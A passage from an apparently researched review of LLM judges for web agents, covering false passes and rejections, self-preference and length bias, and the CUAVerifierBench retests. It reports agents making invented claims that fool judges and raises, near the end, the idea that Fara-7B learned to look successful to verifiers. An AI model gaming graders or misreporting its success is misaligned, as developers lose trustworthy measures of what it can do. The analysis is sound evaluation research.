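| 48, at 1/16 resolution | 90.6% | 85.6% |
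| 192, at 1/64 resolution | 86.6% | 82.3% |

The judges did best with a few clear images. The experiment changed the number of images and their sharpness together, so some of the drop in performance may come from text that was too small to read.

Those screenshots were evenly spaced through the attempt, which on a long web task could skip the one page that shows whether a filter worked. WebJudge therefore scores every screenshot for relevance and keeps the useful ones. The Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each requirement. With either method, if the scoring model gives the decisive page a low score, the final judge will not receive it.

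### Rejecting attempts that succeeded

Judges also reject good work. Under WebJudge's prompt for Online-Mind2Web, an agent fails if it filters for "2+" beds when the task asks for exactly two, even if it then opens a suitable listing with exactly two beds.

The same rule makes more sense when the user wants to see the filtered list itself. The prompt also rejects a filter for 2000 to 2014 when the task asks for cars made before 2015. If the user wants the cheapest cars first, that filter could hide cars made before 2000 that belong at the top of the list. Whether an inexact filter matters depends on the task, but a fixed rule applies to every task alike.

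The rule alone does not explain why some judges are strict. With the same WebJudge prompt on Online-Mind2Web, GPT-4o overestimated success rates and o4-mini underestimated them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found a similar contrast in the attempts that nearly every judging method misjudged. With one model the judges mostly rejected successes, and with another they mostly passed failures.

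Some judges reject an attempt over a trivial fault. An early version of the Universal Verifier flagged as unsupported an agent's inference that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. Rosset and colleagues told it to separate minor complaints from serious failures. The AI research agent later added a test of whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, and a list of faults to ignore, such as approximate walking times. These changes corrected more than ten wrong rejections. Loosening a judge can make it pass more failed attempts, so the researchers discarded any revision that raised the false positive rate.

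A judge can also grade an agent on requirements the user never set. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then songs on Spotify by any of the artists performing. An early set of criteria from Rosset and colleagues' system also included ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent lost one point for each of these and failed with 5 out of 9 (56%). Without those three criteria, the same work scored 5 out of 6 (83%) and passed. The remedy was to tell the model to include only what the task requires and grade nothing else.

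In AgentRewardBench, experts and judges also assessed whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects, and GPT-4o flagged far too many attempts. The experts flagged 72 of the 1,106 test attempts. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o, reading the accessibility tree, flagged about 860, including 66 of the experts' 72. These answers did not affect its verdicts on success, but an evaluator who failed every attempt it flagged would reject most of the good ones. GPT-4o passed too many attempts when asked about success, so whether it is too strict or too lenient depends on the question.

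### When the task is ambiguous

Some disagreements between the judge and human graders arise because the task is ambiguous. They may interpret an instruction to "book" a hotel differently, and each verdict is then correct under one interpretation. Akkil and colleagues give another example, a request to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing. Some annotators might consider the task complete once the search results appear, while others would expect the agent to choose a paper and present it to the user.

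The judge also needs to know whether the user gave the agent permission to pay. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, an agent that stops just before paying has succeeded, unless it had that permission. An agent that leaves cereal in the basket could therefore pass or fail depending on its instructions about purchases.

Evaluators also disagree about blocked websites. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. The developers of two web agents, Wilbur and Agent-E, counted a blocked attempt as a failure, while many others do not report what they did. Two more recent sets of rules give opposite results:

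| What happens | Akkil and colleagues | Rosset and colleagues, outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA blocks the agent, which reports the problem | A person may solve the CAPTCHA, or the evaluator may run the task again | Failure |
| The agent cannot use the requested site but gets the correct result from another | Failure | Success |

A judge that applied one grading standard perfectly would still appear to make many errors if the human graders applied a different one. Rosset and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring the agent's process separately, so a blocked agent can still earn full marks for process if it reports the block clearly.

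The best remedy is to settle these questions before anyone grades an attempt. Akkil and colleagues rewrote the unclear WebVoyager tasks, named the website the agent must use, and gave annotators written success criteria for each task. Their annotators agreed 95.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.90 if both passed about 68.6% of attempts, Operator's success rate on these tasks. In the original WebVoyager study, the annotators' kappa before discussion was 0.7. The two studies used different agents and partly different tasks, so the written criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

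## Experiments on self-preference and other biases

GPT-4o has often graded agents that also ran on GPT-4o. A judge shows self-preference if it rates output from its own model or model family higher than the quality warrants. In a benchmark, this would give agents that run on those models an unfair advantage.

Most research on self-preference concerns written text, such as news summaries. Early experiments found it in GPT-4, but later ones with stricter controls traced most of the effect to other causes. The evidence on web agents is mixed and comes from studies with other aims. GPT-4o overstated the success of OpenAI-based agents more than that of Claude agents on one benchmark, but on another it was most lenient toward an agent running on Qwen.

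### News summaries and familiar text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models recognise their own writing and prefer it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In separate prompts, the team asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

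GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models tended to prefer their own. Detecting this preference did not require asking people which summaries were better. Suppose that 70% of the time, GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's. If both models judged only by quality and applied the same standards, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time, and the two figures would add up to 100%. For each pair of models, the actual figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one of the two favoured its own work. A model can do this without recognising its work. For example, a model that favours short summaries will tend both to write them and to choose them.

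To test whether recognition contributes to self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90% after 500 examples, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. They acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation. They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. Xue and colleagues and Lù and colleagues do not name the agent's model in their web judges' prompts, so labels should not affect those verdicts.

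Web judges usually grade one attempt at a time, so ratings of single texts are more relevant to them than comparisons. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also showed signs of self-preference when they rated summaries one at a time from 1 to 5. But GPT-4 very rarely labeled a summary as its own when shown only that summary, even when it had written it.

A judge might favour its own text simply because the wording is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation using perplexity, a measure of how hard a model finds a text to predict:

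perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 stood out for its high self-preference. Compared with human raters, the models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. If low perplexity explains the bias, a GPT-4o judge could also favour another model's answer when its wording is close to what GPT-4o would have written.

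Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the same property in four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for answers from other families. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. They treat this as a description of the data, not as proof that familiarity causes the bias.

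### Separating bias from deserved preference

A strong model may prefer its own answers because it correctly recognises that they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a simple win rate cannot distinguish this from bias. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two.

One way to separate self-preference bias from a justified preference is to use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge could not solve.

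For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment of an answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. The success-rate gap for web agents works the same way, with people supplying the gold judgment.

Even when a judge picks its own wrong answer, self-preference may not be the reason. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a correct solution from any plausible mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They recorded how often a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from another model and asked again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

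self-preference = P(chooses its own inferior answer) − P(chooses another model's inferior answer)

The team repeated four earlier studies with this control, making 37,448 comparisons in all. The control left only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original method would have measured.

GPT-4's self-preference on the news summaries disappeared. It chose its own inferior summaries less often (49% of the time on one collection and 47% on the other) than other models' inferior summaries (about 67% and 70%, calculated from the published differences). These figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

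Some open models still favoured their own answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. This result is based on 50 questions.

A judge can also appear to prefer its own work when it hardly distinguishes good work from bad. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 appeared to favour its own selections more than any of the other nine judges favoured theirs, but nearly every judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. No positive self-preference remained once the analysis accounted for quality and excluded two judges that distinguished it poorly.

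Awuni and colleagues avoid the need for a gold judgment by having several judges assess the same answers, in 9,312 comparisons. The Qwen judge picked Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, 16 points more than it picked the other families' answers on average. That gap includes any real advantage Qwen's answers had. The other three judges picked the same Qwen answers 54.4% of the time, so the Qwen judge favored them by 7.6 points more. All four judges favored their own family's answers in this way, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

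The remaining bias therefore seems to vary between models and tasks. Awuni and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, but *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* tested it on image captions. Several models wrote captions, then scored their own and each other's. The judges tended to favour their own captions, but GPT-4o's self-preference was relatively low.

### WebVoyager's three judges and three agents

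Hongliang He and colleagues made a similar comparison on web agents. They ran the WebVoyager agent on GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, then had each model grade all three versions. The table gives the resulting success rates on the 643 tasks.

| Agent's backbone | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4V as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4V | 63.0% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
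| Claude 3 Opus | 55.4% | 52.8% | 61.6% |

Each judge gave its highest score to the agent running on its own model, and He and colleagues describe this as a bias towards their own results. But GPT-4o's lead of 1.1 points under its own grading could be real. Comparing two judges on the same two agents removes both the agents' true difference in quality and any leniency that a judge applies equally to both:

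(64.1 − 63.0) − (55.5 − 57.1) = 1.1 + 1.6 = 2.7 points

This calculation, which He and colleagues do not make, shows that the two judges differ by 2.7 points in how they compare the agents, but not which judge is biased. GPT-4o might favour itself, GPT-4V might favour itself, or both might do so slightly.

The difference, about 17 of the 643 tasks, is also too small to rule out chance. When GPT-4V graded the same attempts three times, the success rate it gave the GPT-4o agent had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. He and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for GPT-4o as a judge.

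The choice of tasks adds uncertainty, and the amount depends on how often the two judges disagreed about individual attempts. Given the table, they would have disagreed least if GPT-4o passed everything GPT-4V passed, plus some more. Even then, sampling error would give a range of about −0.1 to 5.5 points. If they disagreed on 15% of attempts, the range would be about −1.5 to 6.9 points.

GPT-4o and Claude disagree much more. GPT-4o scored its own agent 8.7 points higher than Claude's, while Claude scored its own agent 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o's. This 15.4-point difference is too large for sampling error to explain, so at least one of the judges treated the two agents differently for reasons other than their success.

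Human labels could show which one, but people graded only the GPT-4V agent, which they scored at 59.1%. GPT-4V scored its own agent 2.0 points lower than people did, Claude scored it 4.0 points lower and GPT-4o scored it 3.9 points higher. The next table shows the scores each judge would give the other two agents if it made the same error on them.

| Agent's backbone | GPT-4o as judge, adjusted | GPT-4V as judge, adjusted | Claude 3 Opus as judge, adjusted |
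|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.5% | 54.8% | 65.6% |

The three judges' estimates are nearly the same for the GPT-4o agent, but for the Claude agent, Claude's estimate is more than 10 points higher than either of the others. This suggests that most of the 15.4 points comes from Claude, which was also the least accurate of the three judges in the human comparison. But GPT-4V and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI and could share a bias against the Claude agent. A judge's error may also differ from one agent to another, so the adjusted figures cannot replace human labels.

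A judge could also appear to show self-preference because it shares a mistaken assumption with the agent. On Google Flights, the GPT-4o agent often failed to select "one way" for a one-way trip, apparently because it assumed that entering only a departure date was enough. A GPT-4o judge that made the same assumption would pass those attempts, while GPT-4V might fail them. GPT-4V gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of only 28.6% on that website, compared with 51.6% for its own agent. He et al. do not report GPT-4o's verdicts by website, so the published results do not show whether this happened.

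### Gaps from human labels by model family

Online-Mind2Web and AgentRewardBench provide human labels for agents from several model families. Neither study compares the judge's errors across families, but readers can do so by subtracting each agent's success rate under the human labels from its success rate under the judge.

Four of the six agents on Online-Mind2Web use OpenAI models (SeeAct, Agent-E, Browser Use and Operator), and the other two use Claude. Three of the OpenAI-based agents run on the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o that served as the judge. The table gives the average success-rate gap for each group under three versions of WebJudge.

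| Judge | Four OpenAI-based agents | Two Claude agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | +9.1 points | +5.1 points | 4.0 points |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | −2.2 points | −7.0 points | 4.8 points |
| WebJudge-7B with o4-mini | −3.2 points | −5.3 points | 2.1 points |

All three versions rely on an OpenAI model for the final verdict and treated the OpenAI-based agents more favourably, which is consistent with a bias towards the judge's own model family. But the evidence is weak. For GPT-4o, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0 to 8 points for the difference between the two groups of agents. The groups also overlap, since GPT-4o overstated the success rate of the OpenAI-based Agent-E by 6.7 points and that of Claude 3.5 by 6.8.

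Most of the difference comes from the two strongest agents. GPT-4o overstated Operator's success rate by 10.5 points and Claude 3.7's by 3.4. Among the four weaker agents, the gap averaged 8.6 points for the three that ran on GPT-4o and was 6.8 for Claude 3.5, a difference of only 1.8.

The judge also received descriptions of Operator's actions but click coordinates for Claude's. A description such as "selected the lowest price first" gives the judge more information than the coordinates of a click. GPT-4o rejected about 16% of Claude 3.7's successful attempts but only 6% of Operator's, possibly because Claude's record made success harder to recognise.

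Screenshots also differ between agents, but this is a less likely explanation. SeeAct and Agent-E have longer screenshots, which could help a judge find evidence of success, but the two largest gaps are for Browser Use and Operator, whose screenshots cover no more than Claude's.

A Claude judge could help separate these explanations. If it also treated the Claude agents less favourably, the records would be the likely cause, but if it favoured them, family preference would become more plausible. Xue and colleagues used only OpenAI models for the final verdict, so their results cannot settle the question.

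AgentRewardBench offers a fairer comparison because all its agents used the same software. Its simple GPT-4o judge and its GPT-4o agent also used the same November 2024 version of the model. The table shows how far the judge's success rates, based on the accessibility tree, differed from the experts'.

| Agent's backbone | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
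| GPT-4o | +7.7 points | +11.9 points | −6.9 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +9.0 points | +6.5 points | +2.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +19.3 points | +13.1 points | +1.1 points | +9.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 | +5.2 points | – | −3.4 points | +0.5 points |

A judge with strong self-preference should overstate its own model's success most, but GPT-4o did not do this on any of the three benchmarks in the table. On WebArena, it passed 41 of the Qwen agent's 78 attempts, where the experts passed 26, and 39 of the GPT-4o agent's, where they passed 33. On WorkArena++, it was harsher on its own model than on any other.

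These results do not establish a preference for Qwen either. The Qwen and GPT-4o gaps differ by 11.6 points, or nine attempts, on WebArena and by 5.4 points across all the benchmarks. Sampling error could account for both differences.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to model family, is that the judge accepted false claims in the agents' reasoning, which it received for every agent. Two of the four mistakes that Lù and colleagues describe in detail involve the Qwen agent, and in one of them the judge accepted the agent's wrong account of the page. An agent that often writes such accounts could benefit more from this than an agent that shares the judge's backbone.

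### Whether screenshots reduce self-preference

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that language models may prefer their own output. They argue that this is less of a problem for WebJudge because it mainly evaluates screenshots of websites, not model-generated text or images.

This is plausible if self-preference comes from familiar wording. A shop's results page looks the same whichever agent opened it, and its text comes from the shop, so a judge that relies on the page should have little opportunity to favour an agent's style. But the WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer, and the simple judge on AgentRewardBench reads the agent's reasoning at every step.

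WebJudge reads the list of actions as well as the screenshots, and Operator wrote its own descriptions for that list. Screenshots also would not remove a shared blind spot, because a model that overlooks a website setting as the agent may overlook it in a screenshot as the judge.

The available results do not confirm the argument. Researchers ran two GPT-4o judges on the same attempts from AgentRewardBench. The simple judge used the accessibility tree and no screenshots, while WebJudge used the screenshots it selected. The table averages their success-rate gaps over WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++.

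| Agent's backbone | Simple judge, accessibility tree | WebJudge, screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +4.2 points | −3.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +5.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +11.2 points | +4.9 points |

WebJudge gave all three agents lower scores, but their order did not change. Both judges were least favourable to the GPT-4o agent, so the experiment showed no self-preference that screenshots could have reduced. It is also not a clean test of the argument, because both judges received the agent's reasoning.

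The only sign of family preference in the human-labelled data comes from Online-Mind2Web, where WebJudge received the screenshots and actions but not the agent's reasoning or final answer. If text caused most of the bias, the preference would be more likely to appear where the judge saw the agent's text. However, the agents and their records differ too much between the two benchmarks for this result to rule out text as the main cause.

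A direct test of whether screenshots reduce self-preference would use one set of human-labelled attempts and judges from at least two model families. Each judge would grade every attempt twice, once with the agent's words and once without them. If judges favoured their own family less without the words, that would suggest that relying on screenshots reduces self-preference. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Lù and colleagues ran this experiment.

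Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict may also reduce self-preference, and most web judges already do this. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results with their stricter control, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

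### Order, length and style

Self-preference is one of several biases researchers have found in language-model judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) defined position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, and verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers. They looked for self-preference too, but had too little data to decide whether it was present.

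In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers, whereas a web judge normally gives a single attempt a pass or a fail. The table shows which biases could also affect web judges.

| Bias | Could it affect a verdict on one attempt? | Where it could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Order of two candidates | No | Only when a judge compares two attempts |
| Length | Yes | The final answer, the reasoning or the list of actions |
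| Style and familiar wording | Yes | The final answer or the reasoning |
| A label naming the source | Yes | Any part of the record that names the agent's model |

Position bias can be severe. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the two summaries changed places, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% and Llama 2 reversed 89%. The four open judges tested by Awuni and colleagues reversed 55.4%, and the Gemma judge alone reversed 78.8%. A judge that chose at random would reverse half of its choices, so a rate above 50% means the judge is following the position of the answers.

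Position bias does not affect the success rates discussed so far, because the judges graded each attempt separately. It would matter to a developer who asks GPT-4o to pick the better of two attempts. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the judge picks a different attempt each time. Awuni and colleagues point out that this also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs.

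The order of other items in a prompt could still influence a single verdict. For example, Lù and colleagues' prompt lists "Successful" before "Unsuccessful" as the possible answers. An evaluator could check for an effect by reversing the two answers and grading the same attempts again.

The effect of length is harder to study on real attempts. Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by giving judges a longer version of an answer that was no better than the original. All the judges were vulnerable to some degree, but GPT-4 was much less so than the others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all except Skywork. It warns that an overall agreement rate with people can hide such differences.

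A judge of web agents might see a long final answer as more thorough and a long list of actions as more careful work. Comparing long and short attempts would not reveal this bias, because agents tend to take more steps when they fail. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a controlled test for agents that call software tools. The test adds redundant, repeated steps to a correct trajectory and measures how often the judge prefers the padded version.

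KC reports results only for text, using a small Qwen model as the judge. The model preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English trials and 10 of 40 Hindi trials. The trajectory test also compares two versions, but it would be easy to adapt so that a web judge grades the original and the padded attempt separately and the evaluator counts how many failures became passes. The prompt would have to allow harmless repetition, since WebJudge's general-purpose prompt requires the judge to fail an agent that repeats actions without making progress.

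Style could affect any judge that reads the agent's final answer or reasoning, but researchers have not yet established which stylistic features matter. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of text similarity did not predict which answers a judge preferred, but that measure does not isolate features such as lists, formatting or cautious wording. To test a web judge, an evaluator could rewrite an agent's final answer in another model's style without changing any facts and see whether the verdict changes.

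## Retests with newer models and newer judges

Most of the human checks described so far cover agents from 2024 and early 2025. In April 2026, Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase released CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 human-labelled trajectories from computer use agents (CUAs). Rosset and colleagues used it to test the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o and with the later GPT-5.2. GPT-4o passed about half of the attempts that people had labelled as failures. GPT-5.2 passed far fewer of these but rejected more of the successful ones.

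### GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with the same prompts

All 246 attempts come from Fara-7B, Microsoft's small web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 attempts at tasks from WebTailBench, a Microsoft benchmark. Annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the other 106, which are attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, and at least two people graded each of these.

| Method and judge model | WebTailBench: false positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa | Online-Mind2Web: false positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
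|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The published rates imply that people passed about 81 of the 140 WebTailBench attempts (58%) but only about 17 of the 106 on Online-Mind2Web (16%). Because so few Online-Mind2Web attempts succeeded, GPT-4o's leniency greatly inflated Fara-7B's success rate there. GPT-4o passed about 68 attempts (64%), four times the human rate, and people agreed with only 15 of those passes.

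On WebTailBench, GPT-4o estimated the agent's success rate more accurately than GPT-5.2, although it made slightly more errors (about 46, compared with 42). GPT-4o passed about 27 failures and rejected about 19 successes. These errors largely cancelled out, so its estimate of 63% was five points too high. GPT-5.2 passed only about 6 failures but rejected about 36 successes, so its estimate of 37% was 21 points too low.

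The swap helped more on Online-Mind2Web, where the number of failed attempts judged as successes fell from about 53 to 25. The false negative rate rose from 12% to 18%, a difference of only one attempt out of 17 successes. Even with GPT-5.2, the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 74% of attempts, less than the 84% that a judge rejecting every attempt would have reached.

A newer model did not reliably improve WebJudge either. On WebTailBench, replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.2 raised errors from about 40 to 50. Rosset and colleagues kept the prompts and screenshot selection the same in both swaps, so the changes come from the models. GPT-5.2 applied the instructions more strictly, which corrected many wrong passes but also introduced wrong rejections.

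### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier breaks the decision into many smaller ones. One example from Rosset and colleagues is a request to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

1. The model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it receives any part of the attempt. The rubric is a list of separate criteria, each worth a number of points. For the face wash, the agent has to identify the magazine's choice, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as it can without the user's permission to pay.
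2. The model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few per criterion. In this run, the early screenshots matter most for the magazine's ranking and the last ones for the purchase.
3. The model extracts the evidence from those screenshots and checks the rubric's assumptions against what the website offered. It also drops criteria that turn out not to apply. If a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, for example, the criterion for reporting the price counts only if there is such a flight.
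4. The model scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and text alone and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. If the agent's text contradicts a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence. The face-wash agent lost a point for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
5. A separate check looks for side effects that the user did not request. One agent had to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and it also put the sensor in the shopping basket.
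6. The verifier returns a process score and a separate pass or fail for the outcome. It also lists the agent's mistakes and the steps where they happened.

The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. A score of 0.8 or more counts as a pass. The model grades each criterion independently so that the agent doesn't lose points repeatedly for the same mistake. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands has the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets a wrong answer.

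This procedure took 65 model calls to judge an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, compared with one for the WebVoyager judge, although a smaller model can make the 47 calls that score screenshots. The system consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

### Whether the gain comes from the model or the method

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage is "architectural", because switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 improved their kappa only modestly. They also ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, so the effects of architecture and model can be separated on the WebTailBench attempts.

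| Method | GPT-4o: false positive rate | GPT-4o: kappa | GPT-5.2: false positive rate | GPT-5.2: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | 45% | 0.31 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier | 36% | 0.53 | 1% | 0.64 |

Changing the method raised kappa by 0.21 or 0.22, about twice as much as changing the model did. But switching to GPT-5.2 lowered the false positive rate by 35 points with either method, while the better method lowered it by only 9 points with either model. Rosset and colleagues are therefore right about overall agreement, but the near-zero false positive rate they emphasise depends heavily on GPT-5.2.

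With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier still passed about 21 of the 59 failures. A better rubric, written by GPT-5.2, helped little, and the false positive rate was still 34% when GPT-4o did the scoring. GPT-4o's main weakness was therefore weighing the evidence rather than working out what the task required.

GPT-5.2 was also not clearly the best judge. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 each reached a kappa of 0.72 when they wrote and scored their own rubrics, with false positive rates of 7% and 5%. These small differences in kappa may be noise, because GPT-5.2's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts.

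### Labels collected after the annotators saw the verdict

The Universal Verifier's kappa with human annotators on Online-Mind2Web is 0.58. The annotators graded every attempt twice, first without the verifier's verdict and then after reading it, and the 0.58 uses the second set of labels, which the verdicts may have influenced. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude from these figures that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

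The published rates for one run of the verifier are enough to reconstruct the counts at each stage.

| | Before annotators saw the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts people passed | 29 | 17 |
| Attempts the verifier passed | 15 | 15 |
| Attempts both passed | 11 | 11 |
| Verifier's false negative rate | 62% | 35% |
| Verifier's kappa with people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Annotators' kappa with each other | 0.57 | 0.53 |

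The Universal Verifier's improvement came entirely from people withdrawing 12 of their passes after reading its verdicts. Before that, it agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other. Some of the withdrawn passes were real mistakes, but people may also have deferred to the verifier. They weren't shown verdicts from the WebVoyager judge or WebJudge, so the second set of labels also favours the Universal Verifier in comparisons with those judges.

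GPT-4o's poor result doesn't depend on this choice of labels. It passed about 68 attempts, while people initially passed only 29. Even if those included all 29, it must have passed at least about 39 of the 77 attempts that people initially called failures, or roughly 51%.

The first author spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving the verifier on the same 140 WebTailBench attempts used to evaluate it, so its kappa of 0.64 probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. Its 1% false positive rate represents about one of 59 failures, and the true rate could be as high as about 9% from sampling error alone.

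The verifier's developers also built the benchmark, and Browserbase has a commercial interest in the result. Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents* promotes a grading tool based on the Universal Verifier and describes its false positive rate as essentially 0%, although the rate was 8% on Browserbase's own 106 attempts.

Finally, the benchmark covers only one agent, Fara-7B, which Microsoft has already replaced. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Fara-1.5* that the successor of similar size has success rates of 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 86.6% on WebVoyager. Such an agent's failures may be much harder to recognise than Fara-7B's.

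### Grading the same attempts again

Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier to grade about 3,000 attempts by Fara-7B and an agent running on GPT-5. They compared its verdicts with those of each benchmark's usual judge, which is GPT-4o with the WebVoyager method for WebVoyager and o4-mini with WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web.

| Benchmark | Agent | Usual judge | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
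|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's success rate fell by half and GPT-5's by about a fifth, so GPT-5's lead grew from 16 to 33 points. A lenient judge can hide much of the difference between two agents, because the weaker one has more failures that the judge can mistake for successes. GPT-5 still led on all three benchmarks under both ways of grading.

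The lower figures are not the true success rates. No one labelled these attempts by hand for the comparison, and the Universal Verifier also makes errors. On the 140 labelled WebTailBench attempts, the verifier rejected 32% of the successes, which implies a success rate about 18 points below the one from human labels. If it rejected successes at a similar rate on WebVoyager, Fara-7B's real success rate lies between the two judges' figures.

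Part of the drop also comes from the verifier's strict definition of a successful outcome. If a website blocks an agent, the agent fails on outcome but can still pass on process. The process rate was 8 to 24 points higher than the outcome rate in every row of the table.

### Why kappa was 0.70 in 2024 and so much lower here

Hongliang He and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.70 for GPT-4V and 0.72 for GPT-4o. The same judging method scored 0.31 and 0.13 here. Several things changed between the studies, and nobody has tested the effect of each one separately.

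The lower share of successful attempts explains part of the fall in kappa on Online-Mind2Web. People passed 16% of attempts there, and at that rate kappa would have dropped to about 0.5 even if the judge had kept GPT-4V's 2024 error rates. The success rate cannot explain the fall on WebTailBench, where people passed 58% of attempts, almost the same share as in 2024. The judge made many more errors on that set, with a false positive rate of 45%, compared with about 17% to 21% for GPT-4V in 2024.

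The agent is one likely reason. The Universal Verifier counted 0.82 invented or contradicted claims per attempt on WebVoyager for Fara-7B and 0.42 for GPT-5. Unsupported claims easily mislead the WebVoyager judge because its prompt allows it to accept them. Fara-7B's developers also trained it on attempts that automatic verifiers had passed. This could have taught the agent to produce attempts that look successful to a judge, though Rosset and colleagues did not test for that.

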